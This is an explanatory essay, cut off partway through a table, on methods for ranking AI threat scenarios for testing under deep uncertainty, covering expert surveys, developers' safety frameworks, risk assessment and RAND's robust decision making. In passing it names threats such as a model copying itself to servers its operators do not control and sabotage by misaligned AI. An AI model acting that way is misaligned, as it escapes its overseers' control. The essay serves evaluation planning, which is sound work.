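# Robust decision making and other deep-uncertainty methods for choosing which AI threats to test

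## What is deep uncertainty, and why does it make AI threats hard to rank?

AI developers, and the government institutes that check their work, test new models for dangerous capabilities. They may test whether a model can coach a novice through growing a pathogen, break into a hospital's computer network, or copy itself to a server that its operators do not control. Each of these is a threat scenario, a path from a system's capability or behaviour to serious harm, described specifically enough to test. To test even one, a team has to write the tasks, run the model many times, read its output and, for a subject like virology, find a specialist who can judge whether the answers would help anyone. People can describe far more threats than any team has time to test, so teams have to rank them.

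Decision analysts use the term *deep uncertainty* when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the model linking actions to outcomes, the probabilities of the model's inputs, or the value of the outcomes. People often disagree about how likely each AI threat is, and their disagreement goes beyond probabilities, which makes the threats hard to rank.

The pathogen threat can involve all three. Two biologists may disagree about the model if one thinks written advice removes a novice's main obstacle and the other thinks that obstacle is skill at the laboratory bench. They may settle this and still give very different estimates of how many people would try. A colleague may accept all their numbers but disagree about value, insisting that a threat to humanity's survival belongs in a different class from one that could kill thousands. Further research might eventually resolve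 some of these disagreements, but the team has to divide up its hours now.

Analysts in defence, water and climate planning have worked under these conditions for decades and have developed methods for doing so. One of these is robust decision making, which tests a plan against many possible futures instead of a single forecast.

### Knight's measurable risk

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) described two ways to justify assigning a probability to a future event. The first is calculation. Anyone who knows that a die is fair can work out the chance of a six without throwing it. The second is counting past cases. Nobody can deduce from first principles how many buildings in a region will burn down next year, but an insurer can estimate the number from how many burned in the past.

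Once someone has such a number, it matters much less that they can't predict the individual case. In Knight's example, a champagne producer cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the loss becomes a fixed cost that the producer includes in the price, like labour and grapes. A firm too small to see a steady share can pool its losses with other firms, which is how insurance works.

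Counting works only if the cases are similar enough to group together. Throws of a die are, but buildings vary more, so insurers keep splitting them into finer classes and adjusting for the particular house. Knight thought that an equally important category of hazards could not be grouped this way at all, and he reserved the word "uncertainty" for them. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) quotes passages from his book that describe risk as "a quantity susceptible of measurement" and uncertainty as "unmeasurable".

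Some AI harms are measurable. Fraud, for example, leaves victims who can be counted. Most severe threats are not, because there are few or no past cases and the technology changes from one case to the next. A chatbot from 2023 and an autonomous agent from 2026 are too different to treat as examples of the same risk.

A testing team has several members who each assign a different probability to a threat, and no past cases to show whose is closer. This problem remains even if everyone who makes a choice relies on some probability, whether they admit it or not, as critics of deep-uncertainty methods have strongly argued. Knight recognized their point. He described a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls, but not how many of each, and who has to act as if the chances were equal once he is made to bet. But that example involves only one person, so it doesn't settle which probability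 a team should use when its members disagree.

### Two ways to rank, and where each breaks

*Expected-harm ranking* orders threats by probability multiplied by severity. *Worst-case ranking* orders them by the severity of their worst outcome, whatever its probability. In an invented example, a team has two threats on its list, and the experts it consults give a range of probabilities for each.

| Threat | Harm if it happens | Experts' probabilities | Expected harm |
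|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 units | 1% to 5% | 10 to 50 |
| B | 1,000,000 units | 0.0001% to 1% | 1 to 10,000 |

An expert who uses the lowest probability in the range for B will rank A first by a factor of at least 10, while one who uses the highest will rank B first by a factor of at least 200, and both will have done the arithmetic correctly. The ranking flips when the probability of B is somewhere between 0.001% and 0.005%, depending on the figure for A, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether the true probability is above or below that threshold.

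A team could average the estimates for each threat, but the result depends on which average it uses. The ordinary midpoints are 3% for A and about 0.5% for B, which give expected harms of 30 and 5,000. When estimates differ by powers of ten, many people prefer the geometric mean, which averages the exponents. That gives about 2.2% and 0.01%, or expected harms of 22 and 100. B ranks first either way, but a team that divided 100 hours in proportion to expected harm would give A less than one hour using the midpoints and about 18 using the geometric means. The choice of average, which few people outside the team would notice, can therefore determine whether A gets a serious test.

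Ranking threats by their worst case settles the experts' disagreement, because B's million units of harm exceed A's thousand. But someone can then propose Threat C, which does ten million units of harm through a chain of events that nobody present believes in and nobody can rule out. C now ranks first, until someone else thinks of a threat with an even worse outcome. The team ends up spending its time on threats proposed by whoever can imagine the most harm.

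Intuition is not much help in choosing between the two rules. Sandman (2004), who writes on how people respond to risk, gives the example of a technology with a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people. Its expected toll is ten deaths, but hardly anyone thinks about it that way. Most people think that it will probably kill nobody but might kill ten million, and how bad it seems to them depends on which of those outcomes they have in mind.

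### Clarke's case for thinking about possibilities

The sociologist Lee Clarke has argued at length for considering a disaster's consequences as well as its likelihood. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) contrasted *probabilistic* thinking, which is about how likely a disaster is, with *possibilistic* thinking, which is about what would follow if it happened. A reviewer of the book illustrated the difference with a nuclear plant. The probabilist wants to know the chance of a meltdown, while the possibilist wants to know what happens if the plant "has a really bad day".

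One of his reasons is close to Knight's. In the later paper *Possibilistic thinking*, Clarke argued that large disasters do not supply a meaningful distribution of events for working out the odds. Another reason is that the worst outcomes have got worse. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he pointed to the pools of spent fuel beside nuclear plants, a danger that did not exist sixty years earlier, and to the habit of building cities where storm surges are normal. Records from a safer period are little help in judging the risk in such places. He also held that people already think this way and nobody calls them irrational for it. Airline passengers know that crashes are very rare and also know what a crash at thirty thousand feet would mean, and people buy life insurance without expecting to die that day.

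Of these examples, life insurance is a poor one because an insurer can price it from mortality tables, which makes it one of Knight's measurable risks. Air travel has the same weakness. Hurricane Katrina, which Clarke also discussed, was by his own account both predictable and predicted, so the officials who failed to prepare were ignoring a known probability and did not need a new way of thinking. Chernobyl and the attacks of 11 September 2001 are better examples, because a planner could have learned very little about either by counting earlier cases.

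Fukushima may be the best case. Anti-Dismal's *Risk v. uncertainty* (2011) reproduces a passage in which Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, quotes Tsuneo Futami, the director of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in the late 1990s. Futami said that his staff could work only from precedent, that there was none, and that a tsunami had never crossed his mind. Perrow complained that the industry and its regulators took years of successful operation as an assurance and never examined how the plant would withstand a natural disaster on that scale. A testing team that leaves a threat off its list because no model has yet caused it reasons in much the same way.

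Clarke granted in the same book that people need probabilistic thinking, and he spent part of a chapter on how to tell a good "what if" from a bad one. So he saw that reasoning about possibilities needs some discipline, though his critics doubt that this can be achieved.

### The objection that the list never ends

Another sociologist, Frank Furedi, raised the main objection in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), arguing that the question "what can possibly go wrong" continually invites the answer "everything". Possibilities are endless, and a planner who stops asking how likely they are has no grounds for dropping any of them. Furedi added that a lack of evidence then starts to count as a reason for alarm, since the most frightening threats are the ones nobody knows anything about.

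Furedi's gravest example is the Iraq war. In 2002 President Bush said that the United States could not wait for final proof of the Iraqi threat, and his defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, when asked about evidence, said that a lack of it proved nothing. Furedi cited Jessica Stern, a scholar of terrorism, for the view that this precaution left the world more dangerous. His other example is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived. That example is harder to interpret, because an uneventful New Year's Day is equally consistent with a groundless panic and with repairs that worked.

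The security writer Bruce Schneier made a related complaint in *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), where he observed that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear plant might melt down if a country builds it, but society might run short of power and collapse if the country doesn't. Precaution can also cause harm. Risk Management Magazine's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012) recalled that the official inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island expected either no cancer cases or too few to detect. American utilities went on to finish dozens of reactors already under construction but started no new ones for some thirty years, and the magazine argued that the coal and oil plants built instead surely did far more harm. Public fear was probably not the only reason utilities stopped starting new reactors. But a testing team can make the same kind of mistake, because focusing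 on one worst case leaves less time to test for other threats.

Furedi and Schneier both want planners to go back to calculating probabilities, and here their argument is weaker. A reader posting as "kangaroo" replied under Schneier's essay that nearly unique events have no distribution to calculate from, and that inventing one is worse than admitting ignorance. The reader's example was the mathematics banks used to price mortgage derivatives before the crash. The reply seems right, but Furedi and Schneier's objection still applies to the question of when to stop adding threats. Clarke gives good grounds for putting the unprecedented threat on the list, but much less help to a team that needs to take something off it.

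In practice, people who plan for the worst still leave out some scenarios, usually because they judge them too improbable. A review of *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books described the reasoning as a rule that if there is "the smallest significant chance" of a catastrophe, there is no choice but to act. The word "significant" implies that someone has decided which chances are too small to count, without explaining how.

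### Assuming the worst about AI

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025), an essay, argues that American national security leaders should plan for the worst case. It starts with the attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Each overturned a president's plans, although policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind them. Governments had mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms those forces might take.

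Chorev and Predd expect AI to bring even greater disruption, possibly this decade. They accept that nobody can know its path with certainty and ask for humility in comparing strategies. They say leaders should be ready to adapt whether they are bullish or bearish about the technology, so their call to prepare does not depend on a forecast. They write that some measures that look unnecessary today will seem obvious in hindsight.

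Assuming the worst is reasonable advice for a government with no plan. A government can prepare for several crises at once, and much of the preparation, such as clear lines of authority and people who know the subject, will help in more than one of them. The advice is less useful to a testing team. Chorev and Predd mention job losses and the AI-enabled engineering of a deadly pandemic among the fears in the news, and a team that assumes the worst about both still has to decide how to divide 100 hours between them, and when to ignore a third fear.

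Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman took a different approach in the same magazine, *Foreign Affairs*, in 2026. According to UDLAP, a Mexican university, they recommend that policymakers choose a base case and then stress-test their policies against more dangerous alternatives. This lets policymakers consider severe futures without treating them as the forecast. It doesn't settle which alternatives deserve a stress test, and people choosing which AI threats to test face the same question.

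### What a middle path would have to do

A usable rule between the two rankings would need to keep a threat like B on the list even though no one can give it a firm probability. Waiting for the experts to agree won't work because they may never do so, and averaging their numbers can hide the disagreement. The rule would also need to give the team a reason to stop adding threats, chosen before anyone proposes Threat C. Otherwise, the team could add C because it is frightening or leave it out because the person who proposed it is junior.

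Testers can partly address threats that nobody has imagined by holding some hours in reserve. Furedi quotes, with some scorn, an American homeland security risk manager who advised setting aside a ten percent contingency for such dangers. The scorn is a little unfair, because a fixed reserve limits the resources spent on unimagined threats. But the ten percent figure is arbitrary, and a reserve doesn't help rank the threats that people have already described.

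Finding a reason to stop is the harder of the two requirements. If the team leaves C out because it is too unlikely, the team needs a probability for C, and it has no more evidence for that than it had for B's. So the reason has to be one that experts at both ends of the range can accept while still disagreeing about the odds.

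## How are AI threat scenarios chosen for testing now?

Developers and outside testers mostly choose threats by expert discussion. They agree on a kind of harm to worry about, work out which ability a model would need to cause it, and write a test for that ability. Several research groups have also proposed quantitative methods for choosing threats.

### From a threat to a test

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, describe the usual chain, using a cyberattack as the example. The chain starts with a decision, which here is an official's choice about whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The official wants to know whether the system would help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure, and cares only about the next year and one jurisdiction.

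The team then does *threat modelling*, which means working out who might do harm and how, and narrows this to specific threat scenarios. The official's limits rule out some scenarios, such as a nuclear one if the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants. Gekker and colleagues also assume that the official worries only about insiders, developers who already work for the infrastructure's operators.

The team uses the scenario to identify a *critical capability*, the ability that would help the attacker most. It is usually a bottleneck, the hardest part of the job, or something that lets an attacker work on a much larger scale. In the example, the insider can already program and knows the target, so help with either would add little. The team chooses lateral movement, which means getting from one machine on a network to more important ones while still being able to run malicious code.

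Finally, the team sets a threshold, the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. Code that basic security software would catch is unlikely to do much damage on a monitored network. The threshold could therefore be code that moves through the network from inside and will probably escape standard security tools. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while designing the test, so that they don't argue about it after seeing the results.

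A test may measure the wrong thing. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model can discover unknown flaws in software. If the flaw used in the test was in the model's training data, the model can repeat the answer, and if the model has internet access, it can look the answer up. Cutting off internet access prevents the lookup but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers are online.

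The chain works well for turning a threat into a test once someone has picked the threat. But in the example, a single assumption about insiders ruled out every outside attacker. Gekker and colleagues make this assumption only for illustration, and they advise teams to keep revising their threat models because nobody can list them all in advance. They don't offer a rule for a team whose members disagree about whether insiders or outsiders are the greater danger.

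### What developers publish about their choices

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a company policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

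Stelling and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise to make a compelling case that it had mapped "the most likely and consequential threat models". That requires some way to judge likelihood, but they found that no developer published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of different harms in words, and NVIDIA had a formula that multiplied likelihood, severity and observability, but neither company applied its ratings to specific threat scenarios. Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four kinds of risk, and most did not explain why they chose those. None committed to a process for finding new kinds.

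These grades apply only to documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether a company chooses threats more or less carefully in private than its framework suggests.

Some of the documents have also changed. Anthropic issued what Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets four thresholds:

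- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings
- automating the research of large, top-tier teams.

Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that includes its criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess. Publishing the criteria would address part of the complaint from Stelling and colleagues, though a company can state criteria without estimating how likely any of the risks are.

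OpenAI publishes criteria for choosing which AI capabilities to track. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a tracked capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Candidates that fall short, such as autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological threats, go on a separate list for further research. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it was describing new safety reviews that a model must pass before each wider stage of use. Those reviews assess whether the safeguards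 are good enough, not which threats to test.

The law can also affect which threats a company lists. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework but included harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules.

Several developers choose threats partly by how easy they are to test. OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable. Anthropic focuses its evaluations of automated research on AI research itself, partly because that is easier to assess than energy, robotics or weapons development. Stelling and colleagues quote Cohere rejecting nuclear and self-replication risks because studies of their likelihood are immature. There is some sense in this, since a team can't run a test that nobody knows how to write. But the threats experts understand least are also the hardest for them to measure,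 so a rule that favours measurable threats will tend to leave them out, however much harm they might do.

Meta works in the other direction. As of December 2025, according to Stelling and colleagues, it started with outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as the automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network, and mapped the paths that could lead to them. This gives a clear reason for including every scenario, but it doesn't show which path is most likely.

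### Asking 272 experts

Developers could get numbers by asking people who study the risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

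The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards, and again on the assumption that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. These were the five most severe risks without new safeguards:

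| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% interval for that mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

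The method has advantages over a meeting. A junior expert's argument counts for as much as a famous expert's, and people who disagree only because they read a definition differently can discover and correct this. The experts could also express uncertainty by spreading their points over several levels instead of choosing one. Even with pragmatic measures in place, they put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, including dangerous capabilities as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so a testing team has some reason to think that those two won't be resolved without further effort.

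However, the results are weak as a ranking. The top five are within 0.05 of one another on a five-point scale, and their intervals for catastrophe overlap. A team also can't use the mean severity scores to rank risks by expected harm, because the levels on the scale are very unequal. Suppose one risk is certain to cause "substantial" harm (level 3, up to 99 casualties), and another has an even chance of causing negligible harm or a catastrophe that kills a million people. Both have a mean severity of 3, but the expected number of deaths is below 100 for the first and about 500,000 for the second.

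The intervals are also narrower than the range of expert opinion, because they show how precisely the study measured the panel's average. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is. Disagreement was greater for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than for those with precedents, such as cybercrime. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%.

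Calibration is another problem. The panel was made up of AI risk specialists, many of them volunteers, who each rated only their own areas. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They describe their figures as broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but a tenfold error could easily reverse a ranking.

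The categories are too broad for choosing test scenarios. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone attacker with an off-the-shelf tool, and no test of a model could measure competitive dynamics. The study can help a testing team decide which general areas to look at, but the team still has to choose scenarios within them.

### Breaking a threat into steps

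Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened. They list the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core, for example, and estimate how likely each sequence is, which shows them where an extra safeguard would help most. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure for AI systems, with a workbook for assessors.

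Assessors start from a taxonomy of a system's features, such as what it can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and look for hazards connected with each. They then trace the path from the feature to harm in society. For each path, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, each of which may span a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. The workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

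Wisakanto and colleagues respond to a real weakness in current practice, which they describe as selective testing based on undocumented assumptions about priorities. A team that chooses threats in discussion is already judging how likely and how severe they are, but outsiders can't check its judgments. If the team wrote down its assumptions, a critic could point to the step that looks wrong. Working through a taxonomy should also turn up threats missing from the usual lists, and using broad bands for likelihood and severity avoids claiming precision that nobody has.

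Splitting a threat into steps does not remove the uncertainty. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps in sequence, and assessors put the chance of each, given the ones before it, between 1% and 10%. The chance of all four is then between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. Errors in different steps may partly cancel, but not if the assessors are all too optimistic or all too pessimistic.

Nuclear engineers can narrow their ranges because they have failure records for pumps and valves. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that modern AI systems don't break down into parts with known failure rates, and that a system may fail in ways its designers never considered. Assessors must therefore choose their bands largely by judgment when a threat is new. If two assessors choose bands that are far apart, the procedure usefully records why they disagree, but the team still has no single number to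 rank by.

### Separating the storytellers from the estimators

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from the problem that someone has to think of a threat before anyone can estimate its probability. They propose that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and that another group, experienced in insurance, estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much it would cost.

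Their model is an exercise that the American government runs under its terrorism insurance programme. In one round, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb carrying radioactive caesium exploded in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. No such attack had ever happened, but the scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

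In the AI version, an agency writes one story and sends it to the underwriters, who estimate its probability and severity and also track real events. The agency combines their estimates into an updated figure for that type of risk, publishes it with the story, and then writes another story.

Carpenter and colleagues use a simple insurance model to show what an analyst loses by skipping this process. Let λ be the number of catastrophes of one type expected each year, and ξ the average loss from each, so that the expected annual loss is λξ. An analyst who doesn't speculate systematically might still think of that type unprompted, with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate is wrong by

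(π − 1) × λ × ξ,

which is negative whenever π is below 1. For example, a catastrophe expected once in 1,000 years that would cost $50 billion has an expected cost of $50 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it will underestimate the annual cost by $40 million on average. The shortfalls add up across every type of catastrophe that the analyst might miss.

This is a good argument for writing scenarios down before ranking them. The proposal also addresses the worry that a list of possibilities never ends. The writers can make a story as alarming as they like, because separate underwriters can judge it almost impossible. A detailed story may also show where someone could have prevented the disaster, and a tester can look for the capability involved at that point.

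But the calculation assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which is much of what they would have to achieve in practice. If vivid stories make them consistently overestimate, an analyst who speculates could end up further from the truth than one who never does. Carpenter and colleagues consider this possibility and find that separating the two groups helps if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme, but they do not test whether real underwriters would.

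The terrorism exercise is also a better precedent for estimating losses than for estimating probabilities, because the insurers' main task was to estimate what the Atlanta bomb would cost. A more detailed scenario is less likely to happen exactly as written. The chance of a bomb at that corner on that Tuesday was practically zero, but a planner needs the chance of any similar attack in any city. Somebody has to decide which attacks count as similar, and that decision could greatly change the estimate.

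### Britain's risk register and the wrong pandemic

The British government has long combined scenarios with estimates of likelihood. Officials prepare a classified national risk assessment and publish a shorter version, the National Risk Register. For each risk, they describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", leaving out the most extreme and implausible versions, and score the scenario's likelihood and impact.

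The register has used both a likelihood floor and a short horizon. In the 2015 edition, the lowest band of likelihood for accidents and natural hazards started at 1 in 20,000 over five years. The 2023 edition covered the next five years for those risks and the next two for deliberate attacks. A floor gives officials a reason to stop adding threats, but to apply it they need to know whether a threat's likelihood is above or below it. The experts' estimates for Threat B fell on both sides of 1 in 20,000, or 0.005%. A short horizon can leave out a danger that will take ten years to develop but needs preparation now.

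For years the assessment treated pandemic influenza as one of the most serious risks to the country. In the 2017 register's influenza scenario, half the population might fall ill and as many as 750,000 people might die. The register listed new infectious diseases separately, with a scenario of several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths. COVID-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom.

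The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza. The inquiry found that officials had relied too much on that one scenario and had planned to cope with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread. Findings like these are one reason some researchers prefer to plan for AI crises around the capabilities responders would need, whatever the cause.

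A government can list a threat and still be unprepared for it if the listed version is too mild, as this case shows. An AI testing team could make the same mistake by testing thoroughly for one kind of cyberattack and assuming the result applies to other kinds.

It doesn't show that officials were wrong to think influenza more likely, because a less likely event sometimes happens first. Officials could have imagined a coronavirus pandemic, since SARS had spread between countries in 2003, and they might have written a better scenario with the method they already had. An inquiry into one disaster also doesn't cover the emergencies that the same assessment helped the country handle. To learn whether another method would have done better, someone would have to apply it, without hindsight, to what officials knew in 2019 and see whether it would have led them to prepare for a coronavirus.

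## How does robust decision making test a plan against many futures?

Robust decision making (RDM) starts from a plan rather than a scenario. Analysts run a proposed plan through many possible futures in a computer model and look for the futures in which it fails. Then they change the plan and try again. British officials, by contrast, picked one pandemic scenario, influenza, and built their strategy around it. RDM comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces. It grew partly out of an argument there about whether computer models of war were useful.

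### The Falklands argument

In the early 1980s RAND was putting a lot of effort into combat simulations, which it hoped would help the American military choose weapons and strategies, but some of its staff distrusted them. In April 1982 Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands, and within days Britain sent a task force to retake the islands. The ships needed weeks to get there, and everyone knew roughly which forces would meet, so the sceptics challenged their colleagues to use the time to predict the war. Their colleagues declined, saying that the models were meant to give insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned whether a model could give useful insight if nobody could trust its predictions.

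Britain won the Falklands War but lost a ship to an unexpectedly effective missile attack. Probably no model would have forecast that hit, but the planners didn't need a forecast of it to decide which ships to send and how to protect them. A simulation that varied the missiles' accuracy could have shown them how the task force would fare if Argentine missiles worked much better than expected. With the accuracy fixed, no number of runs would have revealed that danger.

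### Models that explore

In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, the RAND researcher Steven Bankes (1992) worked out what it means to use a model in this way. The paper includes a cautionary tale about American commanders who commission a combat model that covers everything that might affect a battle. The model grows to several million lines of code, with hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its operators can run only a few cases. Occasionally someone finds that a tiny change in one input changes the result substantially. Critics dispute the assumptions, and each revision risks new bugs. Eventually the commanders abandon the model and start building another.

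Bankes thought a large model could work well if it could be tested. Digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions are enormous, but they have been very successful because engineers can compare them with experiments. Nobody can test a combat model of World War III this way. Adding detail to an untestable model makes it look more realistic without giving anyone more reason to believe it.

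Bankes's RAND article *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) distinguishes two ways of using a model. A *consolidative* model combines existing knowledge into a single program that, once tested, can be used in place of the real system to predict what it will do. An *exploratory* model shows what follows from a set of assumptions, and analysts run it under many different sets without treating any of them as true.

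Working out what a set of assumptions implies can be useful even when nobody knows which assumptions are right. A few harmless-looking assumptions may together produce a result that surprises the person who made them. Sometimes partial knowledge is enough to settle a choice. For example, if a ship's missile defence is worth its price even when the enemy's missiles are assumed to be poor, analysts can recommend it without knowing how good the missiles are. Bankes compared the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work through an argument too long to hold in their heads. He thought that using a computer should not make an argument more convincing, just as writing it on a blackboard does not.

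Analysts can't run every case. Twenty uncertain inputs with ten possible values each make 10²⁰ combinations, which would take a computer running a million per second about three million years. Running only the extreme values isn't safe either, because a model may behave well at both ends of a range and badly in the middle. According to RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling*, choosing which models and cases to run is the central problem of the approach. Analysts therefore have to defend their research strategy, including how they sampled the possibilities and how they drew conclusions from the runs. A critic can inspect those choices more easily than an expert's hunch, but if the critic and the analysts disagree, no experiment is available to show who is right.

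### Finding the assumptions that hold a plan up

RAND developed *assumption-based planning* to help the United States Army adjust its plans after the Cold War. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) explains that an organisation can often trace an unwelcome surprise to an assumption its leaders had forgotten they were making. Planners who use the method list the assumptions behind a plan. An assumption is *load-bearing* if the plan would fail without it, and *vulnerable* if it could turn out to be false during the life of the plan. The assumptions to worry about are both load-bearing and vulnerable, as was Britain's assumption that the next pandemic would be influenza.

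Suppose an AI testing team spends nearly all its biology hours on what a model could do for novices, because it assumes that experts would gain little. If that is wrong, the team has tested for the wrong users, so the assumption is load-bearing. It is also vulnerable, because models keep getting better at specialist work. The planners then have several possible responses:

- A *shaping action* makes the assumption less likely to fail. The developer could restrict the most advanced biology functions to vetted researchers.
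- A *hedging action* prepares for the assumption to fail anyway. The team could run a small pilot with experts now, so that it has tasks and contacts ready.
- A *signpost* is an observable event or measurement, chosen in advance, that triggers a change of plan. The team could commit to moving half its biology hours to expert users once a model outscores specialists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

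Much of a signpost's value comes from committing to it early. If a team sees the result before deciding what would count as worrying, it can always find a reason to continue as before.

Reading through a plan works best for finding assumptions that matter on their own. But a plan may succeed when either of two assumptions is wrong and fail when both are. Thirty assumptions make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, which is too many for a committee to discuss. A computer can work through them quickly if someone has written a model that connects the assumptions to the plan's results.

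### Agreeing on the decision first

RDM combines the search for fragile assumptions with exploratory modelling. In conventional analysis, people first agree on what the future will be like, then choose the best plan for it, and finally check how much that choice depends on the forecast. Robert Lempert, one of RDM's main developers, called this "predict then act" in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (2021). RDM's developers also call it *agree on assumptions*, because the parties must share a forecast before they can proceed. In their alternative, *agree on decisions*, the parties start with a proposed plan, test it under everyone's assumptions, and use the failures to improve it.

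Making a forecast first and then choosing a plan works well when the forecast is good. Lempert argued that under deep uncertainty this approach leads people to underestimate what they don't know, and that rival forecasts can produce gridlock. He also noted that disagreements over values often become disagreements over facts. Someone who dislikes a plan may find it easier to attack the forecast behind it than to say what is wrong with the plan.

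Changing the order helps because people can agree on an action for different reasons. Two biologists who disagree about how many people would try to grow a pathogen may both think a cheap test is worth running. If the right choice depends on that number, RDM won't settle the dispute, but it can show them that this is the number to argue about.

The work begins with framing, in which the parties write down what is at stake in a table known by the initials XLRM. Lempert described a study of a regional transport plan for Sacramento, California, whose contents fit the table as follows:

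| Part of the table | What goes in it | Sacramento's transport plan |
|---|---|---|
| X: exogenous uncertainties | Factors the planners do not control | Fuel efficiency of cars; how strongly driving responds to its cost and to economic growth |
| L: levers | Actions the planners could take | Targeted transport investment; more compact development |
| R: relationships | The model linking actions and uncertainties to results | A simple model fitted to the planning agency's own travel model |
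| M: measures | How the parties will judge the results | Mobility, equity and greenhouse gas emissions in 2035 |

The table separates kinds of disagreement that people often confuse. Someone who thinks cars will become more efficient disagrees about X, and someone who cares more about equity than emissions disagrees about M. The analysis can include both views. A dispute about R is harder to accommodate because it may require a second model.

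Next, the analysts run each plan in many futures, where a future is one complete combination of values for the uncertain factors. According to Lempert, they usually do thousands to millions of runs. In the Sacramento study, the analysts sorted the runs into those that met all the region's goals and those that missed at least one.

The analysts then look for what the failures have in common. A list of several thousand failed runs is no help to a planner, so they normally use an algorithm to describe the failures in a few simple conditions. This step is called scenario discovery. They might find, for example, that a transport plan misses its goals when cars stay inefficient and driving rises quickly with incomes.

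Once the weaknesses are described, the parties can compare the trade-offs between plans. A plan that holds up in the bad futures often performs worse than other plans in the good ones, and somebody has to decide whether to accept that. The parties can also design a better plan, often one with signposts, and put it through the same tests. They may even change the framing, for example by adding an uncertainty that nobody mentioned at the start. The process has no fixed end, so the parties stop when they are satisfied with a plan or run out of time or money.

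### Three plans in four futures

To compare plans across futures, analysts need a definition of robustness, and the choice of definition can decide the winner. The invented table below gives the payoff of three plans in four futures, where higher is better. The number in brackets is the plan's *regret*, which is

regret = best payoff available in that future − this plan's payoff in that future.

In Future 1, for example, the best available payoff is Plan A's 16, so Plan B, which pays 12, has a regret of 4.

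| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Average payoff | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 (0) | 10 (0) | 1 (4) | 0 (5) | 6.75 | 0 | 5 |
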